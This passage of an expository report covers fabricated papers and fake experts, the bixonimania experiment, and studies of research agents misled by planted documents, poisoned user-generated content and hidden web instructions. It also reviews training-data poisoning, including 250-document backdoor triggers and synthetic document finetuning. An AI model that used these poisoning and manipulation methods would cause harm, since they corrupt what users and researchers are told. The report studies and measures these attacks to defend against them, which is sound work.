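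As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records, and they had not yet raised the citation counts of the genuine papers they cite. Semantic Scholar listed two other papers by Elara Voss, one of them with a legitimate DOI from a conference in North Macedonia. The Zenodo records could still reach indexes that draw on DataCite, such as OpenAlex.

### Accidental ghosts and deliberate ones

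Many of these invented people come from carelessness. Brzozowski and Chung found a reviewer named Vasquez among the sample customer reviews in a website template, so a business that forgets to replace the samples will publish her review even if it never used a language model. Novelists who let a model name their characters also spread these names, without deceiving anyone.

In other cases, the invented person has a model's default name, but the deception is deliberate. Maiberg reported in August 2026 on Research Gold, a company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work and named Elena Vasquez as its founder. It removed her after the story appeared. Earlier that year, a false rumour circulated on Facebook that Alex Pretti, a nurse whom US Border Patrol agents had killed, had lost his job for misconduct. The fact-checking site Snopes found that the "executive director" quoted as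 the source, also named Dr. Elena Vasquez, did not exist.

The Zenodo uploader may likewise have used whatever names a model offered, but registering 1,655 documents under two false journal titles and backdating them by several years had to be deliberate. False details are better evidence of coordination than an odd name when somebody had to choose them, they repeat across many records, and they all help the same person or organisation.

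### Fake think tanks and fake journalists

Political operators invented experts before language models made it easy. In a statement reproduced on the mirror site Hack Liberty, Meta describes an older Russian network that used five Facebook and three Instagram accounts to promote a supposedly independent think tank based mainly in Turkey. The people behind the accounts posed as locals in Turkey, Canada and the United States, and recruited others to write for the think tank's website. Meta's automated systems had already detected some of the accounts, and the network had almost no following when Meta removed the rest.

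Newer operations are more elaborate. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which they presented as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They appear to have controlled it through a single invented person, "Mia Clark", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

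The centre's staff in Latin America were real and apparently did not know who employed them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been their own original research. Checking whether the researchers exist and the interviews took place might therefore reveal nothing wrong, because the operators had hidden only who ran the centre and why.

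The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen publications between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators wrote mainly about the US-Iran conflict, and used ChatGPT to polish the articles and prepare pitches to editors. One of the journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had a column in a small Florida newspaper, according to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026). The London-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the seven and has since removed their author pages, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Others appeared on the community pages of the US site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without review.

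OpenAI discovered both operations because the people running them used ChatGPT, which the Russians used mainly to write progress reports for their superiors. OpenAI could not detect operators this way if they ran a downloadable model on their own computers. The editors who accepted the Iranian articles evidently did not notice that the writers were invented.

A recipient can sometimes spot a fake identity from an email. In April 2026, a reporter called "Michael Chen" asked an AI policy group to comment on a state bill. The message offered only written questions, came from a generic address and revealed the article's loaded headline. Searches found no such reporter at the publication, which was AI-generated, according to Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*.

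### Borrowing real scholars

The International Burke Institute took the names of real academics. Its website gives an address in Israel and lists hundreds of experts, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Šlerka (2026) reports in *International Burke Institute* that one listed expert, the vice rector of a Czech university, knew nothing about the institute until a journalist called. At least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never heard of it either.

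Investigators at OpenAI found the institute while looking into AI-generated social media posts that promoted it, and traced the accounts to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that they checked 36 articles the website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One was a study of migration by Kate Hooper and two colleagues, which the institute published under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist. Because Howell is a real professor and the research is genuine, a reader can discover the false attribution only by finding the original article or asking Howell.

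The copied articles lent respectability to the institute's own index, which is supposed to measure the sovereignty of nearly 200 countries and ranks Russia fourth. OpenAI judged that the operation had reached few people directly, but Šlerka reports that the index and several of the institute's studies have appeared in reputable media and academic texts. The institute told The Jerusalem Post that it publishes original research and credits its sources in full, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's findings. Real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

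Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that, according to Meta, the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Brandt doesn't say how many papers there were or whether any site accepted them. Even so, this is direct evidence of a political operation using the same methods as the Zenodo uploader.

### Fake and colluding reviewers

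An invented expert can also approve papers. Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers, and a dishonest author can suggest an invented person, or name a real scientist but give an email address that the author controls. The author or an accomplice then writes a favourable review. In 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 articles from the *Journal of Vibration and Control* after uncovering a ring that had used assumed and fabricated identities to review papers.

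Outsiders can rarely measure such rings because most journals keep reviewers' names secret and because retraction figures, such as MDPI's, count compromised review together with paper mills. The cluster of *PLOS ONE* editors who sent their papers to one another shows that real people can achieve the same result as fake reviewers.

The Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, the suspected paper mill whose papers turned up in clinical guidelines, combined real people with an invented organisation. According to Digital Science (2025), more than 120 publications from 2019 to 2022 listed the network, and they had 331 authors between them. Some researchers associated with it received public money. The false affiliation supplied the prestige, so nobody had to invent authors, and checking that each author was a real person would not have exposed the network.

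### Evidence that AI systems were the target

The operations that OpenAI exposed targeted people, at least in part. The Iranian writers pitched their work to editors, and the Burke Institute's promoters paid for advertising on social media. An AI system might still absorb the material, but that alone would not show that anyone intended this.

Internal plans have leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, UK and EU sanctions for spreading Kremlin disinformation. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, examined 73 files describing plans for Wikipedia-style websites, news outlets and fake think tanks. According to a document on a German project, the firm had created 200,000 web pages and aimed to edit 100 articles a month and use them to "train" six AI platforms. The journalists used internet address records to confirm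 that 42 websites shown in the files existed. The files show that the firm wanted to influence AI, but not that any model changed its answers.

Without such documents, investigators would have to judge from a network's behavior whether it was aimed at AI systems. It would be telling if operators regularly asked chatbots about their subject and rewrote their pages after each unsatisfactory answer, or if a website gave search crawlers text that it hid from human visitors. A lack of readers is much weaker evidence, since propaganda written for people often fails to find any. The Zenodo papers, for example, had little visible audience, but a business selling publications would also want working DOIs, and the records don't point to any particular conclusion that the uploader wanted an AI system to repeat.

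A chatbot's answer does not show what whoever wrote its source intended. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. The claims reached the tools, but propaganda written only for people could reach them too. The size of a network does not show its purpose either, because an attempt to mislead AI may need only one false identity, such as the invented author of the preprints on bixonimania, a nonexistent disease.

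## What research agents do with a false source

Bixonimania is an eyelid disease that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented with her team in 2024. She had been teaching students where language models get their data and wanted an example they could trace from a few web pages to a chatbot's medical advice, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Chatbots repeated the invention. Other researchers have since run controlled experiments to measure how often a false source changes an agent's conclusions and what makes this more likely.

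### The bixonimania preprints

The team published two Medium blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The earlier preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on Preprints.org on April 26, 2024, under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It describes a pink discoloration of the eyelids that affects about 1 in 90,000 people and may come from blue light. It also reports that software can detect the condition in photographs with 92% accuracy. The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, followed on May 6.

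The team filled the papers with clues that they were fake. Straight after the accuracy figure, the earlier paper states that "this entire paper is made up", and it describes its subjects as "totally made up individuals". It credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. The authors' university does not exist, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser". The paper also gives blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. Osmanovic Thunström expected a human reader to notice all this and did not expect the preprints to reach chatbots.

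In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light". OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Smithsonian magazine, which takes these replies from reporting in *Nature*, adds that some answered questions about the disease by name and others answered questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen.

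The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India and found that those with more severe pigmentation spent more time at screens. In discussing this result, they described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light and cited the second preprint. Their reference list includes the preprint's full title, which ends "an RCT with an r-BS design".

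The journal *Cureus* retracted the paper on March 30, 2026. According to the notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*), the editors lost confidence in the work's accuracy and provenance because it had three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. On April 10, three days after *Nature* published an article about the experiment, Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint for "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the earlier one.

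The case shows that fabricated research can reach chatbot users, but not how often. The published accounts give example replies but not the number of questions the team asked or the number of correct answers. There was also no control, such as a second invented disease that nobody had written about. A chatbot may treat any made-up name as a real disease, and Copilot's remark about a rare condition would fit almost any of them. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that it had used the team's material, unless the question already contained that detail.

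The case also doesn't show whether the chatbots picked up the disease in training or through web searches. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use for training, and the live information that chatbots take in from the internet. The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from live searches, which probably found the blog posts and perhaps the first preprint. The blog posts were at most a few months old, which left little time to train and release a model. The first preprint was online for only the last five days of April 2024, and the second did not yet exist. Later answers could have come from either route. Osmanovic Thunström also believes that the *Cureus* citation made the models more likely to treat the disease as real, but she bases this on her impression of their answers, not on a comparison of rates.

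An invented word also makes deception easier, because a search for "bixonimania" could at first return only what the team had written. Most research questions have a real literature that could contradict a fake paper.

### One false document among real ones

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents in the search results of agents working on 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a standard test for research agents. For each task, the language model DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote one false conclusion with specific numbers. The model also invented 15 institutions, five each of high, medium and low authority.

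DeepSeek then wrote four documents for each institution, presenting the false conclusion as that institution's work: a scientific paper, a news article, a blog post and a social media post. This produced 60 documents per task, or 6,000 in all. Five models with web search checked every document. If any of them judged its central claim to be real, DeepSeek revised the document and the five models checked it again. The researchers kept only documents that all five judged false, and removed poor ones by hand, which left 5,933. They also checked all 100 false conclusions themselves against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed work.

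One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false answer is that a 2024 version of the chemistry program Gaussian has a new feature that solves the problem, makes simulations at least 17.3% more accurate and is already used by 92% of research groups. One version of this claim comes from an invented "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" and another from a forum for software enthusiasts. Genuine papers would not mention the feature, even to deny that it exists, so an agent could expose the fabrication only by checking the program's own documentation and finding no such feature.

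Zhu and colleagues tested two openly available agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. The agents searched the real web, and the researchers added the false documents to their search results without publishing anything online. They measured the false-conclusion adoption rate (FCAR), the share of reports that endorse the planted conclusion. Reports that only mention, quote or refute the conclusion do not count. DeepSeek scored the reports and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

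Without planted documents, the FCAR was 0% for all six combinations of agent and model. One document raised the average to 54.7%, two to 59.5%, and three to 61.0%. With five, the average was slightly lower, at 58.3%. The agents never reached the false conclusion without a planted document, which is strong evidence that the document caused the error.

The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. They could not alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. The table compares Gemini Deep Research's FCAR with the average for the other agents.

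| Planted documents | DeerFlow and WebThinker | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| One paper, high authority | 54.7% | 27% |
| Up to three papers, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Up to three papers, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Up to three papers, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Up to three blog posts, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| Up to three news articles, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
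| Up to three social media posts, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

Gemini was more sensitive to the number of documents and much more sensitive to authority. An agent might reasonably trust its user's files more than search results, so these rates may not apply to false papers that Gemini finds by itself. Even so, Gemini rarely accepted the same kind of file when it came from an obscure institution.

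That caution would not help much against a determined fabricator, because the only signs of authority in this experiment were a name and a matching web address. The documents attributed to prestigious institutions were no better written than the others, and none of the institutions existed. An agent that trusts a famous name without checking the affiliation gives fabricators a reason to use famous names.

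The style of a document mattered more than its institution for DeerFlow and WebThinker. Papers produced the highest FCAR and social media posts the lowest in all six combinations. This may be because Zhu and colleagues' papers were longer and denser than their posts, with more methods and figures for an agent to copy into a report, rather than because they looked scientific. A test with papers and posts of equal length and detail could separate these explanations.

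### When the document arrives

Moving the false documents from their relevance-ranked positions to the front or back of the search results made almost no difference. The average FCAR was 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last. The agents received about ten results per search and could read the whole list, so the test shows only that position within a short list hardly matters. A citation ring that lifts a fake paper from the hundredth place to the tenth could still determine whether an agent sees it.

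Timing mattered far more. The FCAR averaged 40.5% when the false documents appeared in an agent's first search and 85.5% when they appeared in its last, just before it wrote the report. The late rate ranged from 77% to 94% across the six combinations. The average was 44.2% when the documents could turn up in later searches during the research, but that figure is less comparable because the agent saw them only if they matched its queries.

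An agent that reads a false claim early still has time to find other evidence, and the claim may drop out of its notes. WebThinker benefited most from early exposure. Its FCAR was 27.7% when the false documents appeared in the first search, about half of DeerFlow's 53.3%. When they appeared at the end, WebThinker did slightly worse than DeerFlow, at 87.7% against 83.3%. Its early advantage therefore seems to come from the work it does after reading a document rather than from better judgment of the document.

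Two things have to happen before an agent adopts a planted conclusion: its searches must return the document, and it must then believe it. Zhu and colleagues measured both steps. Because no agent adopted a false conclusion without having retrieved a planted document,

FCAR = (share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a planted document) × (share of those tasks in which it adopted the conclusion).

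| Agent and model | Retrieved | Adopted after retrieval | FCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro had a fairly low FCAR, mainly because its searches missed the planted documents more often. Once it had retrieved one, it was the second most likely of the six agent-model combinations to be misled. More capable models were not consistently safer. DeepSeek scores highest of the three models on a general index of ability, yet Qwen had the lowest FCAR in both agents. The gap between the two agents was statistically significant only for Intern-S1-Pro.

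The high retrieval rates also show a limit of the experiment. DeepSeek wrote each document for one specific task, and the researchers placed it where the agent would search. Outside the experiment, a fake paper first has to get into an index and match the agent's query, so 54.7% is not the chance that a fake paper somewhere online will mislead an agent.

### Judging a document false, then using it

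DeepSeek, Qwen and Intern-S1-Pro, three of the five models that checked the documents, also ran the research agents. Each model had classified all 5,933 documents as false, but as agents they endorsed the documents' conclusions in 50% to 76% of their reports.

The five checkers have a perfect record because the researchers revised or discarded any document that a checker accepted. The experiment therefore does not show how well the models detect false documents in general, and it gives no rate of false alarms. A model that calls almost everything false would pass the same check. In the BadScientist experiment, o3 flagged nearly half of the real papers along with most of the fakes. An agent that strict would reject much of the genuine literature.

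Despite these reservations, the contradiction remains, since the agents adopted conclusions that their own models had correctly rejected. The difference in tasks probably explains this. A checker receives one document, is asked whether its central claim is real, and can search for the answer. An agent has to write a report from dozens of documents, and its instructions do not require it to verify each one. It also works from its own notes. In the WebThinker runs that Zhu and colleagues inspected, DeepSeek retrieved false material early, then recalled and reused it when writing the report. By then, the agent may treat a claim as already established. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

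Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found a similar contradiction and named it the "knowledge-action gap". They added one false website to the real search results for each of 300 harmless questions, then judged whether the answer showed the harm the website was meant to cause. GPT-4.1-mini's answers showed that harm in 90.5% of trials when it answered directly from the search results. When the researchers used the same model separately to filter out unreliable websites before an agent saw them, the two agents they tested failed about half as often.

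When GPT-4.1-mini was used as a filter, however, it caught only 44.2% of the false websites. Many of its failures as an agent may therefore come from not recognising a false source. It mostly caught the clumsy websites, and the researchers had not tried to make the false websites hard to detect. Zhu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that models fail to act on what they know, because the model had already rejected every document in it.

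### How far warnings and second checks helped

Telling agents to be careful has had mixed results. Dong and colleagues added a reminder that websites may be unreliable, and it made little difference. Zhu and colleagues gave the agent more detailed instructions to treat anything it retrieves as unverified, accept an important claim only with a primary source or independent confirmation, and qualify or omit claims with weak support. On DeerFlow, these instructions lowered the FCAR from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

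The other defence tested was a second agent, running on the same model, that checked the finished report. It identified the claims that mattered to the conclusion, searched for evidence on each, and corrected, qualified or removed those that failed the check. With this defence, the FCAR was 20% to 58%.

Combining the instructions with the second agent worked best for DeepSeek and Qwen, and lowered the rate for one of them to 15%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination gave 62%, worse than the instructions alone (57%) or the second agent alone (58%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the second agent sometimes found the planted documents again and took them as confirmation. It searched the same contaminated results as the first agent, which would also happen in practice if a fake paper were in a public index. A second agent's check is independent only if it uses evidence that the fabricator does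 not control.

The FCAR also counts only false conclusions that survive. An agent could lower it by hedging every statement, so these figures do not show whether the defences weakened or removed true statements.

### Differences between models and search methods

Dong and colleagues tested 17 models, and the results varied far more than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The safest combination was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with control over its own searches, which gave a harmful answer in 4.6% of trials. Models that reason step by step before answering generally did better than those that do not. The ranking is out of date because all the models are from 2025 or earlier, but the range shows that AI search systems differ in how easily false sources mislead them.

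The 300 questions covered five kinds of risk, including hidden advertising, biased sources and web pages with concealed instructions for the AI. Misinformation was the most dangerous on average. When GPT-5 controlled its own searches, it never followed a concealed instruction, although it remained vulnerable to other risks. Developers have trained models to resist such instructions, which are recognisable as commands, but a fabricated paper contains none and looks like the evidence the agent was sent to find.

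How the agent searched also mattered. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 90.5% of trials when it received a single set of results, 77.8% when it could choose its own searches, and 57.4% when it ran in a research agent that reviewed its findings and searched again. Much of this improvement came from searching more. When GPT-4.1-mini could decide when to stop, it failed in about 74% of trials whether its limit was three searches or nine, because it usually stopped early. When the researchers made it use every search, it failed in 50% of trials with three searches and 37% with nine.

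The false website appeared only in the first search, so each further search added only genuine results. More searching would help less against a fake paper from a paper mill if later searches returned other papers from the same mill. Extra searches can also make citations less reliable, since Onweller and colleagues found that the cited pages supported fewer claims when agents made more tool calls.

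Users would find it hard to notice that a false source had influenced an answer. A language model rated how helpful the answers seemed on a scale of 0 to 100. With agents that chose their own searches, answers averaged 92.2 with the false website present and 91.4 without it.

*SafeSearch* measures how agents handle difficult cases, not how often they fail in ordinary use. The researchers kept a question only if the false website had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. In unaltered search results, they found that 380 of 8,933 top results (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites. They also gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 health questions, and switching on web search changed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases. The researchers read these cases and found that the model had often become more willing to accept risky or unproven treatments.

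### Whether the false text reaches the agent

A false source can also be text added to an existing page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Such pages made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and the same few pages kept turning up for different questions on a topic.

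The researchers simulated the effect of adding one sentence, about 13 words long, that promoted an invented product or business. They changed only the text the agents received, not the real pages. The agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs named the invented product. For Co-STORM, 31% of all reports named it. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, in which the added text was at most 4% of the words, 30% to 53% of the reports written after retrieving the altered text still named the product.

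Results varied widely by topic. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in 67% to 100% of the reports whose agents had retrieved the altered page, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. In a separate test on health supplements, with 460 questions adapted from online forums, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound about 10% of the time. After an early version of the research became public, a forum on medical supplements recognised that it was under attack and changed its moderation.

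Removing all such pages from the results stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Simple software for spotting unusual text did not reliably identify the added sentences or the affected reports.

Some commercial agents may be less exposed. On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations led to pages that anyone can add to, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) for OpenAI's agent. The researchers could not test the attack on either product without putting false text on the live web. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies and found that none had tested a commercial product all the way from a poisoned source on the web to the finished report. Zhu and colleagues' test of Gemini did not cover that whole process either, because they gave it the documents.

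False sources can also change the criteria an agent uses to compare options. Luo and colleagues ran 3,520 trials in an offline copy of the web, where some pages introduced a made-up standard for comparing products. The pages gave the agent no instructions, yet the product they were meant to help became the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Ordinary promotional text and concealed instructions had almost no effect under the same conditions. A fabricated paper could plausibly have the same effect by introducing a bogus measure of quality, even if all its statements about a particular drug or method were true.

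Luo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bi and colleagues, in which fabricated pages that confirmed one another made agents less able to recognise suspicious evidence. But Zhu and colleagues found that adding more documents after the first had little effect. Both results could hold if repetition adds little but apparent confirmation from separate sources adds more. This would make paper mills and citation rings a greater concern, because their papers often cite and agree with one another.

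### Retracted papers

A retraction warns an agent about a fabricated paper, but it may come late. The *Cureus* paper was in the literature for 16 months before its retraction, and the preprint it cited was online for 23 months before its withdrawal. Until then, an agent that excluded every retracted paper would still have accepted both.

A retraction notice can help only if the agent sees it. Without web access, the models Thelwall tested failed to recognise most retracted articles, so an agent cannot rely on what its model remembers. Clear labels helped the models in Gracia's legal test, but those models had only two short passages to compare. Zhu and colleagues' agents accepted claims that their underlying models could reject in a similarly simple setting. An agent might likewise read a retraction notice early in a long task and still use the paper's findings in its report. None of the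 agent experiments by Zhu, Dong, Zhang and their colleagues included retracted papers, so they do not show how often this happens.

The *Cureus* paper's own findings may still be right, as with other retracted papers. The notice does not state that the 250 patients were invented or that screen time is not linked to dark circles. An agent that reads the notice has good reason to stop citing the paper as evidence for that link, but no reason to report that the link has been disproved.

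## How fabricated papers change a model through training

Training on a fabricated paper shifts a model's weights slightly so that the paper's wording becomes more probable in similar contexts. The model may then repeat the paper's claims even when it does not search.

Nobody has trained a model on real paper-mill output and measured what changed. Wang and colleagues found little direct evidence of published papers affecting later AI systems. Proving such an effect would require tracing a particular paper into a particular system. The available evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant chosen false text in the training data.

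### What a model retains

A model can learn the parts of a false report separately. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires and charged only 24 with lighting them deliberately. They also trained other copies of the model on corrected posts or neutral text.

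The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. Models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 for those trained on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the original figure of 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed 8 of the 15.

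In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording independently. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 67% of answers when they gave the wrong number, 183, and in 58% when they gave the correct number, 24. When passages described the charges correctly but gave the wrong number, no answers claimed arrests, although 42% repeated the 183.

The models also gave the exact number less often as training continued. When asked how many people police had charged, they gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies early on and in only 3 of 48 at the end, but most of their final answers were still far too high. The neutral models often overestimated too, so the posts explain only part of this error. A model trained on a fabricated drug trial might similarly stop giving the invented effect size but still describe the drug as effective.

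### What makes a false claim stick

The effect of a fabricated claim depends largely on how often the model sees it and how much true text contradicts it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest. They varied the share of statements that gave a plausible wrong answer, such as the tiger.

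| False share of the statements | Answers that repeated the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

The share of unclear answers stayed between about 25% and 35%, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the wrong one rather than becoming more uncertain. The switch tended to come suddenly, after a long period in which the models' preferences hardly moved. The training text covered only these facts, so it was far more concentrated than a real corpus. But the importance of the ratio suggests that a false claim about a heavily studied drug would face much more opposition than one about an obscure gene that only paper mills have written about.

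Consistency matters too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the model's preference for the correct solution as

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every possible wrong solution).

A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters (weights), scored 59.0%, while the smaller ones did not favour the correct answer. When the errors all followed one false rule, the largest model scored 48.8%, so training had not favoured the correct answer. A different kind of false rule gave a score of 55.6%, slightly favouring the correct answer, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

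If scientific text behaves similarly, scattered honest mistakes may partly cancel out, but a false result that a paper mill repeats across many papers will not. However, the models were tiny and did arithmetic and algebra, and nobody has tested the idea on scientific papers.

Plausible claims are also easier to implant. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chatbot model. For each fact, another language model wrote thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented the fact as true, and the researchers trained the chatbot on them, a method called synthetic document finetuning. Invented recent events and subtle technical errors were easier to implant than absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The probability the original model assigned to a false statement was a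 good predictor of whether it could be implanted.

Churina and colleagues found, by contrast, that familiar, concrete facts were easier to overturn than specialised ones. But the wrong answers they used were simple substitutions, and replacing "cheetah" with "tiger" conflicts with much less other knowledge than changing the law of gravity. A typical fabricated finding is plausible and often concerns a narrow question on which the model has learned little, so it is probably among the easier claims to implant.

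There is less evidence about when in training a model is most vulnerable. Text seen late has less clean text after it to weaken its effect, and a short final round of training can be very sensitive to small amounts of text. The 100 bushfire passages, for example, came to only about 4,500 tokens. More pretraining does not reliably protect a model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on surprising truths and common misconceptions at different points in pretraining, and found that they switched back and forth between favouring what was true and what only sounded true.

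### How many documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt.

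Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, while 100 did not. For the largest models, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. These models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra text did not dilute the effect. Anthropic says the result applies to simple triggers for low-stakes behaviour.

Adding ordinary text to the training data probably does not weaken the effect of a trigger phrase, because the phrase appears only in the poisoned documents and the model never learns a different response to it. But a false claim about a known drug can be offset by true text about that drug, and a larger corpus will usually contain more of that text. The figure of 250 documents therefore cannot be used as a threshold for false medical claims.

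In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical text, as judged by clinicians who didn't know which model had written it. The measure of success was a higher rate of harmful statements, not a specific response to a specific phrase.

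Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted 50 false factual comparisons (for example, that California is larger than Texas) and 50 product preferences in training data. The planted text made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about a million tokens per claim if divided equally. After training, the models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. Another attack in the paper worked with only 0.001% of the data, but it used a gibberish trigger, and the researchers did not test false claims at that proportion.

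Slocum and colleagues usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents per false fact, or 1 to 5 million tokens. They could often use fewer unique documents by repeating them. For plausible facts, 2,000 documents shown many times worked about as well as 40,000 shown once. Generating 40,000 documents cost between $16 and $80, depending on the model used.

| What the researchers planted | Type of training | Dose that worked |
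|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | From scratch | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens |
| Medical misinformation (Alber and colleagues) | From scratch | 0.001% of tokens |
| 100 false comparisons and product preferences (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) | From scratch | 0.1% of tokens, the only dose tested |
| One detailed false fact (Slocum and colleagues) | Fine-tuning a finished model | 2,000–10,000 documents, 1–5 million tokens |
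| 100 misleading passages on one event (Tian and Rizoiu) | Continued training on a small corpus | About 4,500 tokens |

A large body of poor papers, by contrast, has no single target. The academic PDFs used to train Olmo 3 average about 9,600 tokens each. At that length, the 32,786 suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues collected would contain about 315 million tokens, or 750 times the dose in the trigger experiment. But if each paper concerns a different gene or molecule, any one false claim may appear only once or twice in the training data.

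A model might instead learn a general falsehood from the papers, for example that nearly every microRNA studied affects cancer. To look for a threshold, researchers would have to choose an outcome like this and train models on corpora with different amounts of paper-mill output.

### How deep implanted beliefs go

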